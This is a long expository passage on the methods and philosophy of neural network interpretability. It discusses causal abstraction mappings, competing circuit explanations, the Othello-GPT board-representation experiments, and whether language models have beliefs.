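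For example, a network may have to decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both fail to match. One algorithm for this checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Given a pair of cups and a pair of hats, it answers "yes". If we replace its result for the first pair with the result for a cup and a spoon, it answers "no". An experimenter makes the corresponding swap in the network, using activations from a second input, and checks whether the network also answers "no". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

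A variable in a network rarely has neurons of its own, so researchers rewrite the activations in new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and convert the result back. They usually restrict the change of coordinates to a rotation, which they train to make as many swaps as possible succeed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible rewriting. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs it, on five assumptions:

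- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

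Under the second assumption, the activations at every layer identify the input. A free enough mapping can therefore work out the value of any variable in the algorithm and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, the reverse mapping can choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The mapping can thus do all of the algorithm's computation itself.

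The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer almost certainly satisfies the second, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it doesn't imply that a chess program is running the word processor WordStar. It also doesn't show that anyone could find the mapping in practice.

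To find out, they trained reversible neural networks to serve as mappings. They first studied a small network that solved the matching-pairs task more than 99 per cent of the time. With rotations, the algorithm above fitted the first two layers much better than the third, as earlier researchers had found. With the nonlinear mappings, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. Even when the network's weights were random, the best nonlinear mapping reached more than 80 per cent.

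A different algorithm, which remembers the first object until the end, stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy under every kind of mapping. The researchers suspect that the mapping it needs was too complex to learn from so much data. When they trained a mapping on only 1,000 examples, it got more than 99 per cent of those examples right.

They also tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and names the other. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with the nonlinear mappings, the algorithm fit untrained models of every size almost perfectly. In the largest model, the most complex mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training, even though the model began to master the task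 only after about 3,000 steps. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A restricted mapping can still allow more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every part, and they found 85 circuits that could each do the task alone. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activity. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

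The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables when their values were swapped. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to fit them.

The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different account.

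The totals exaggerate the conflict because the same algorithm found in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. A network might do the same calculation twice, in which case both explanations would be true. But two different algorithms that both pass every test raise a problem. Williams and colleagues' explanatory pluralism can't easily resolve it, because pluralists recommend different descriptions for different purposes, and here the purpose was the same.

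When the tests so far cannot distinguish between several explanations, a new kind of test can sometimes separate them, as dimming the lamps did for the two alarm networks. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will show which one it is, but looking at them or weighing them will not.

### A linear mapping can join unrelated directions

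*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear mappings can make a network appear to use information that it ignores. If nonlinear mappings are too powerful, then allowing only linear ones does not fully solve the problem.

"Attributing Representations to Neural Networks" describes a hypothetical language model with an added idle neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Suppose its activation is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A second neuron sets the verb to "is" when its activation is below zero and "are" when it is above. Both subjects are singular, so the second neuron's activation is below zero for each, say −1. The two activations are then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman".

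The direction (0.71, 0.71) weights the two neurons equally. The activations for the man's sentence project onto it at about −2.1 and those for the woman's at about 0.7. To give the man's sentence the woman's value, we move its activations 2.8 units along the direction, which adds 2 to each neuron. The result is (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". The two sentences differed only in the idle neuron, but moving along this direction also changed the neuron that controls the verb. The swap therefore wrongly suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women.

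The researchers found the same false connection between gender and verbs in a real language model, without adding a neuron. Their mapping was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. They also proved that pure rotations can create such connections, under stricter conditions.

Their second case is a plausible hypothesis, unlike the rule about verbs, which nobody would seriously propose. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If a language model does this too, then replacing its "carry" state during this sum with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, rotations could not reliably produce this effect, but the slightly freer mapping could.

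Further tests suggested that the connection was spurious. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and another, at right angles to it, changed the answer by ten. For a real dependence, that of verbs on singular and plural subjects, the corresponding directions lined up. The researchers could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense if the model uses it to carry. When they deleted both coordinates, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent.

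The deletion is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can compensate for lost components. The model may also represent the carry in some nonlinear form that this mapping does not capture.

### What the remedies catch

Comparison with an untrained network is an easy test that exposes many false positives. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. They evaluated the results with a standard automatic method, in which one language model describes what activates each dictionary element and another uses the description to predict when it will be active. The scores were similar for random and trained models. This can happen because even a random network starts from the same vector each time it receives the same word, so a sparse autoencoder can find elements that respond to particular words. Such elements are easy to describe,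 but they are not evidence of anything the network has learned.

If a trained network scores no better than a random one, the score is not evidence of learning. The trained network may still have learned something, since the test may be too easy for both.

Testing a mapping on new inputs is another safeguard, but how those inputs differ from the training data matters. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the training and test data shared no sentences but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the nonlinear mapping failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and the rotation did reasonably well. The mapping's earlier success on the untrained model had apparently depended on familiar names.

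Requiring the mapping to be linear also helps. In another experiment, the same team trained small networks to solve a logic problem with one of two algorithms, so the team knew which algorithm each network had learned. From the second layer on, rotations, which are linear, fitted the learned algorithm almost perfectly and the other one only about 65 to 75 per cent of the time. Nonlinear mappings fitted both almost equally well. But strictly ruling out nonlinear mappings would miss some real vehicles. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence by giving each position its own order of magnitude. The choice of probe has also mattered for networks that play the board game Othello.

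Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits it under some mapping, because the mapping would let an experimenter control the network as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. If a child can solve the matching-pairs task with shapes and faces because she has a general grasp of sameness, she should also manage it with arrows. An explanation of her success should help us predict that, but a mapping we had to construct case by case for shapes and faces would not.

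### Does compression justify simple mappings?

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Dennett's compression test for real patterns provides one if we count the length of the mapping along with the lengths of the algorithm and any exceptions.

This explains what is wrong with the clock. Matching 1,000 steps of the wheel requires a mapping with 1,000 entries, each assigning one of three positions. Specifying them takes about 1,585 bits, as many as listing the wheel's positions directly, so the clock contributes nothing. A mapping from the wheel's own states needs only three entries, however long the wheel runs.

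The length of a mapping's description depends on the language used to describe it. We can describe a rotation briefly using weighted sums, and we may be able to describe a spiral briefly using angles and distances. If we choose weighted sums because we already prefer linear mappings, we only repeat that preference when we favor mappings with short descriptions.

There are two ways out of this circle. One is to base the language on what the network computes. The next layer computes weighted sums, so a property that a weighted sum can extract is available to it in a single step. The other is to fix the language before looking at the data. At most 2^*k* mappings take exactly *k* bits to describe. If a wrong mapping has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, the chance that any wrong mapping of that length passes all *n* tests is at most 2^(*k* − *n*). For 100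 bits and 200 tests, this is negligible. For 10,000 bits and 200 tests, the bound is far above 1 and rules nothing out. A short mapping that passes many tests is therefore unlikely to have passed by luck, whether or not networks are simple inside.

Compression has other limits as an account of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They also require the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. But this requirement needs a limit on mappings too, because an unrestricted mapping could match the steps of almost any correct algorithm to the activations.

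The false "carry" in Llama is a different kind of error. The mapping that produced it was only slightly more complex than a rotation, and it worked on sums outside its training data, so its success was not luck. The researchers had to examine how the two directions were related and check whether the model could add without them to expose the error.

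## Testing a claim of representation: the Othello-GPT experiments

Researchers have used nearly every kind of evidence discussed so far to test the claim that Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, internally represents the state of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network and made the claim in *Emergent World Representations*. Others have since revised the claim, repeated the tests and proposed a different account of how the network works.

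In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

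### Legal moves from lists of moves

Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million weights. It receives a game only as a list of moves (such as F5, D6, C3), with each of the 60 playable squares encoded as an arbitrary token. Li's team did not give it the rules or the layout of the board. They trained it on 20 million games in which a program picked at random among the legal moves, so the training favoured legal moves but not good ones.

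In new games, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To show that memorised games cannot explain this, Li's team trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. When the team tested this copy on games it could not have seen, its most probable move was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

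These results are good evidence that the network behaves as if it took account of the board, but they don't show that any layer encodes the state of the board. A transformer can use the whole list of moves at every step, so it doesn't need to store the state of the board from one move to the next.

The figure of 99.99 per cent also covers only the network's top prediction for each move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which is low at first but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports that the network's accuracy drops to 98.67 per cent on the move after a pass. A player must pass when they have no legal move, and the list of moves does not record the pass.

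### Reading the board from the activations

Li's team trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in an essentially nonlinear form. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might compute the board itself, by reading the list of moves from the activations and applying the rules of Othello. The untrained network's activations also preserve information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe got a quarter of the squares wrong when it used them.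 This is some evidence that the probe doesn't compute the board itself, but it is not conclusive, because training might make the list of moves easier to read without making the network compute the board.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The probe was 99.6 per cent accurate in the best layer, whereas a linear probe for black and white reached only 75 per cent.

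Suppose a layer stores two numbers for an occupied square. The first, *m*, is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, *t*, is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can read *m* directly, but no weighted sum of *m* and *t* with a single cut-off sorts all four combinations by colour, so a probe for colour has to be nonlinear.

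Much of the board is easy to predict, so high scores are less impressive than they look. Garg trained simple classifiers that were given who had placed each disc and when, but did not compute captures. They scored about 80 per cent. In Garg's tests, the linear probe for black and white scored lower, at 74 per cent, so it provides no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent and closed 92 per cent of the gap between the simple classifiers and a perfect score. A linear probe could hardly compute the captures itself, so the network must do most of that computation.

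### Mine and yours, or black and white

The activations carry information about both properties, since a nonlinear probe can recover the colours almost perfectly. Information alone therefore does not determine whether a vehicle for square F3 has the content "F3 is black" or "F3 is mine".

One reason to prefer "mine" is that the rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, so which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. If the network stored absolute colours, it would need separate rules for black and white, or some way of converting between them. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that attend only to the current player's past moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

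Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seemed the natural labels to people looking at a board, and when linear probes for those labels failed, the network's encoding looked more complicated than it is. The label "mine" can also mislead, because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides and has no discs of its own. "Mine" here means "held by whoever moves next".

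Even the word "board" relies on a convention that assigns each token to a square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this convention among the *bridge principles* that connect the network to the game. If the same 60 tokens stood for switches on a control panel that obeyed the same rules, the training data and the network would be identical.

### Changing one square

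To find out whether later layers use the encoded board, Li's team edited it and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match:

1. Give the network part of a game, and read the board from its activations with the nonlinear probe.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it. Work out from the rules of Othello which moves would be legal on the changed board.
3. Adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reports the changed board.
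4. Run the next layer, adjust its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Take the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the changed board. Count the illegal moves it includes and the legal moves it leaves out.

For example, suppose the player to move holds F3 and F4, the opponent holds G3, and E3, F2 and H3 are empty. Considering only row 3 and column F, H3 is legal because it would trap G3 against F3, and F2 is illegal because the disc next to it is the player's own. If we change F3 to the opponent's colour, H3 should become illegal because the player no longer has a disc to trap G3 against, and F2 should become legal because it would trap F3 against F4.

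Nanda and colleagues replaced the small adjustments with a single addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They could also "erase" a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: change a square, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
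| Li: change a square, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Both lists contain *N* moves, so errors come in pairs: for every illegal move on the network's list, a legal one is missing. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network's list had no errors in at least 94 per cent of positions.

The boards that no legal game could produce are a particularly good test, because copying games from the training data or recognising familiar positions would not help the model with them. Its predicted moves still followed the edited board as well as they did for legally reachable boards.

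### Why a specific change is better evidence than damage

Researchers can also test whether a network uses some information by erasing it. In *null-space projection*, they train a linear probe for a property and then remove the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

Here *h* is the activation vector and *w* is the direction, scaled to length 1. The projection of *h*′ onto *w* is always zero, so that probe no longer works. The researchers then train another probe and repeat the procedure until no linear probe succeeds. If the network now performs worse, they infer that it had been using the information.

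Harding objects to relying on this method because performance may fall for reasons other than the loss of the property in question. Suppose that erasing "F3 is mine" from Othello-GPT also removed some information about how far the game had progressed. The network would probably make more illegal moves, even if no later layer used the state of F3.

Replacing one state with another leads to a much more specific prediction. Suppose that ten of the 60 playable squares are legal, and that an edit should make exactly one of them illegal and one of the other 50 legal. Only one of the 10 × 50 = 500 possible exchanges is right, so random damage would rarely produce it. Yetman quotes a similar standard from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who expects a change to a representation to alter behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content".

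The edits to Othello-GPT also avoid a weakness of the mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied, which were trained to make swaps produce the right outputs. Li's probes were trained only to predict the state of the board. The expected moves came from the rules of Othello and were not used to train the probes. The researchers chose which layers to edit by seeing what worked best, but that choice could not have given the network information about which squares should become legal in each of a thousand positions.

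### A collection of local rules

In the LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) suggest that the network computes the board state with many independent rules, each of which covers a small area and is only roughly correct. They think it probably has no single compact procedure for doing this.

One of these rules applies when somebody has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. It pushes the encoded states of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 is "mine". The encoded board is then wrong in the early layers, and later layers usually correct it.

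Lin's team found similar rules for legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs along a line can make a move legal. For about three quarters of these patterns, a neuron in layers 4 to 6 responded almost exactly when that pattern, or another that allowed the same move, was on the board. Other neurons mostly tracked how many moves had been played, which helps predict legal moves because moves to corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game.

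Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a decision tree, which uses a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is D1 yours?". Trees of at most four questions fit 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well.

They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern and measured the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. For squares away from the centre, this probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. This is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. However, the probability usually fell much less, which shows that these neurons account for only part of the prediction.

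The local rules are not an alternative to a representation of the board. "If F3 is yours, F4 is mine and F2 is empty, then F2 is legal" is a rule for using such a representation, and the rule about A4 helps to explain how the network produces one. The evidence does count against the idea that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of Othello in the short, general form a person would use.

The network's architecture may have ruled out most alternatives to local rules. A person can update the board after each of up to 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers. It also cannot build each new board from the finished previous one, as one comment on Lin's post explains, because it computes that board in a layer too late to use as an input. Another comment points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like many unrelated local checks if a computer ran all the checks at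 once. So the local rules could be a parallel version of a simple algorithm, although nobody has shown that they are.

Nanda and colleagues found a more direct challenge to the claim that the network relies on its encoded board. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, the network may predict the legal moves from simpler features, such as which squares are empty and what surrounds them. But editing the encoded board in late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The encoded board therefore affects the predicted moves throughout the game, but it may not be all that determines them.

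### Other networks and other games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven had error rates below 0.1 per cent for the next move. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

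Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether the models' activations had a common structure, by looking for a linear map that aligned one model's activations with another's. The average similarity after alignment ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

That seems too generous. The aligned models had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose an illegal move between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so they can hardly have shared an accurate representation of the board. All of them received the same lists of moves, which could make their activations similar even if none of them represented the board. The earlier edits are much better evidence, because they test how the network uses the states in question.

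Results for Othello-GPT also depend on the training data. Li's team trained one version on about 140,000 championship games, and its first choice of move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues recount that this version failed Vafa and colleagues' consistency tests. It would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Researchers who make claims about Othello-GPT should therefore specify which version they mean.

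The original linear probes treat "F3 is mine" and "F4 is mine" as unrelated directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) use a probe that builds each direction from a part for the square and a part for its owner. If the network itself combines squares and owners in this way, it has something closer to a general notion of "mine" than to 64 separate ones.

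Cao and colleagues studied how the network's activations change when a move breaks the rules. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or was out of turn. A simpler detector used only the size of the shift in activations from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal one higher 68 per cent of the time. These results show that the activations contain information about the rules, but Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the network uses that information.

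### States that never occur and pathways that lie dormant

An intervention can put a network into a state that it would never enter on its own. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc from the encoded board, the list of moves still included a move to that square, and in Othello a filled square never becomes empty again. Othello-GPT produced the right moves anyway. This shows that later layers can use the encoded board systematically, but their behaviour in impossible states may not reliably indicate what they do in ordinary games.

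Othello-GPT also reverses some edits. In one of Li's examples, the researchers changed the disc on C4 in one layer, and the next layer changed it back. The edit lasted only after they repeated it in later layers. The network presumably restored the disc using information from earlier layers or earlier moves, which the edit had not changed. An experimenter who changed only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use its representation of the board.

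Interventions can mislead in another way, which Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023. For example, a small network might have one input, *x*, and three hidden neurons with activations *x*, 0 and *x*. The output adds twice the second activation to the third, so it always equals *x*. The first neuron carries the input but has no effect on the output, and the third supplies the output's entire value. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies.

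If *x* is 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose an experimenter swaps in the value from *x* = 3 along a direction that gives equal weight to the first two neurons. This adds 1 to each of them, so the activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The edit produces this output by changing the first neuron, which normally has no effect on the output, and activating the second, which is normally dormant. It leaves the third neuron, which normally determines the output, unchanged. The experimenter could therefore wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along the edited direction.

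Makelov and colleagues reported effects like this in real language models. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that the definition of an "illusion" was too broad, because it also covered explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its interventions. The basic problem remains, because Sutter and colleagues have since found the false link between gender and verbs in a real model.

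The edits to Othello-GPT are less likely to have this problem than many others. In the small network, a probe trained to read *x* would gain no accuracy by giving the second neuron any weight, because that neuron never varies. An experimenter is more likely to include a dormant neuron when searching for a direction that changes the output, but the Othello probes were trained to read the board. Singh and colleagues also provide evidence from unedited games. They worked out which squares a neuron should respond to by comparing its incoming weights with the probe's directions, then checked this against the squares that best predicted its activity. The two methods largely agreed for many neurons, which suggests that the network also uses the edited directions during normal play.

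### How far the result extends

Joshi and colleagues argue that a causal claim should specify the quantity the experiment measures, the interventions it covers, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For Othello-GPT, the quantity is the average number of errors in the predicted moves. The interventions change one square at a time, and the positions come from a particular collection of games.

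The experiments support a claim about that average. They don't show that the board is the network's only route to a legal move, or that the same edit would work in a network trained on different games. Joshi and colleagues draw on research into *transportability*, the question of when a causal conclusion from one setting holds in another. A conclusion is more likely to carry over if the part of the mechanism it concerns stays the same, so evidence about which neurons read the board is useful even though the edits had already succeeded.

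The variation in their data also affects what researchers can learn. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which researchers cannot separate in texts where the two always change together. In ordinary Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so any property of the board is also a property of the list. Researchers can separate the two by editing the encoded board while leaving the moves unchanged, or by changing the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) define a family of games with the same board and move tokens but different rules for legal moves or for captures, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards in different games.

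### The same data under three accounts

On Dennett's account, the network's success with unseen openings is enough to justify describing it as taking account of the board, because an observer who knows the rules can predict which moves it will favour without looking at its weights. But the observer must attribute the right aim to the network. Someone who expected the version trained on random games to choose good moves, as Dennett expected of a chess computer, would predict badly, because that version spreads its probability roughly evenly over the legal moves. A claim about an *internal* representation also requires a state that helps to regulate the behaviour, and the edits provide the evidence for such a state. Dennett's account is compatible with the network computing the board through hundreds of untidy rules.

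Functional accounts reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. The probes show that the activations carry information about each square, and the edits show that the network uses it to predict legal moves. The encoded board can also be wrong, as in the early layers when the rule about A4 fails. The most direct test of Harding's criterion of misrepresentation would be to find games in which Othello-GPT chooses an illegal move because a square is wrongly encoded, correct the encoding, and see whether the network then chooses a legal move. On Shea's account, the content depends partly on what training rewarded. Training rewarded legal moves, and whether a disc belongs to the next player explains success at that task more directly than the disc's colour does.

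Egan could accept all these results and still regard "board" and "mine" as part of a gloss. Her theory proper would describe a function from lists of moves to 64 values, the directions that carry those values, and their effects on the output. She would say that we call the values a board because we want to explain success at Othello. Nanda and colleagues come close to this view when they imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could count as representing distance nonlinearly or distance squared linearly, and they suggest that the natural choice may be "in the eye of the beholder".

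The experimental results limit the choice of description, though. If a direction stands for "F3 is black", adding it should have the same effect on F3 whichever player is about to move. The direction actually follows "F3 is mine", so adding it makes F3 black on black's turn and white on white's. An interest-relative account can leave open whether to speak of discs, switches or abstract values, but it has to be consistent with that result.

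## Whether language models have beliefs, and where to look for them

In the Othello experiments, researchers looked for the states of 64 squares. Beliefs are harder to look for because they can be about anything a sentence can state. Under Dennett's intentional stance, we attribute beliefs to a whole system based on its behaviour, while interpretability researchers look for them in its parts. A 1990 paper argued that if a system's parts contain nothing that corresponds to particular beliefs, the system has no beliefs, and that this applies to people too.

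### Sixteen sentences in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network to classify sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They encoded each sentence as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature attributed to it. These fed four hidden neurons, which fed a single output. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training data.

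The network stores all this knowledge in 68 weights and five constants that shift the neurons' sums. Every answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number helps with many sentences. The researchers then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its numbers differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. Some earlier computer models of memory gave each sentence its own node in a web of concepts, so a programmer could delete one sentence without changing the rest.

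Their argument runs as follows:

1. According to common sense, beliefs are separate states with contents, and each can cause actions and further beliefs independently of the others.
2. A network of this kind has no separate state for each thing it has learned.
3. If a better theory replaces an old one and includes nothing sufficiently like the things the old theory described, those things do not exist.
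4. Therefore, if the best theory of human memory describes a network of this kind, people have no beliefs.

The first premise comes from how we talk about people. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. When a butler says he stayed at the hotel and came back on the train, either fact is enough to show that he is lying. We ordinarily accept that Clouseau may have relied on only one of them.

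For the third premise, Ramsey and colleagues compare planets with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Planets exist even though astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about them, but phlogiston does not, because nothing in later chemistry is enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. Their conclusion is also conditional on human memory really working like their network, which they leave open.

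### Does a belief have to be a separate state?

Dennett would reject the first premise. On his view, a chess program can think it should get its queen out early even though none of its parts has that content. Egan makes a more general point in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*: quantum physics does not vindicate our belief in tables and chairs, but that does not mean there are none. A theory of networks could likewise leave out beliefs without showing that they do not exist.

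Clouseau is a harder case for this reply. His belief about the train and his belief about the hotel were each enough for him to conclude that the butler was lying, so someone who identifies beliefs with patterns in behaviour can't find out which one he used by asking what he would have concluded without it. If there is a fact about which one he used, it probably concerns what happened inside him, so they may have to say that there is sometimes no such fact.

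The second premise depends on what is inside the network, and Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden, separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument. One candidate is the pattern of activity that each sentence produces in the four hidden neurons. They reply that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern of activity lasts only while the network is processing the sentence. Another candidate is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. But they see no way to separate one such disposition from another, so it makes no sense to say that one was active while another was not.

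Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, addresses the first of these replies by suggesting that a network's standing beliefs are in its weights and its current judgements are in its activations. He also holds that a system can have beliefs without being built around them.

Experiments can partly answer whether standing beliefs are separate. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations a piece at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. A middle layer was especially important. When they adjusted that layer so that the model answered "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

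The edit looks like changing one belief along with some of its consequences. But Chalmers notes that the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". So the stored fact was separate enough to edit, but it depended on the wording of the prompt, unlike Henry's belief about his keys.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

One way to measure how strongly a person believes a statement is to ask them for a probability, *x*, and pay them 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. They maximise their expected payment by reporting the probability they actually assign to the statement. For example, someone who is 70 per cent sure can expect 79 cents from reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents from claiming to be certain.

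Betting is a poor test of a language model's beliefs, because the model cannot collect the winnings and nobody knows whether it would want them. Partly for this reason, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers look for beliefs inside the model. They also thought models did too little for their behaviour to reveal much. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now that models run code, search the web and send emails.

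They set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too, the state should usually match the truth.
- *Coherence*: the state should respect logic, give the same verdict when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
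- *Use*: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

The argument for requiring accuracy is that true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success, and a state that was usually wrong could not do that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable for a system trained on most of the internet to believe.

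Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers are known. On those questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. Coherence can also be tested on questions whose answers are unknown. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system should not accept both that it is even and that it is odd.

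The uniformity criterion mainly helps researchers. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single state to read. Othello-GPT, for example, has states that represent particular squares, and it could have all of them without having a state that represents truth in general. Failing to find a "truth direction" would therefore not show that a model has no beliefs.

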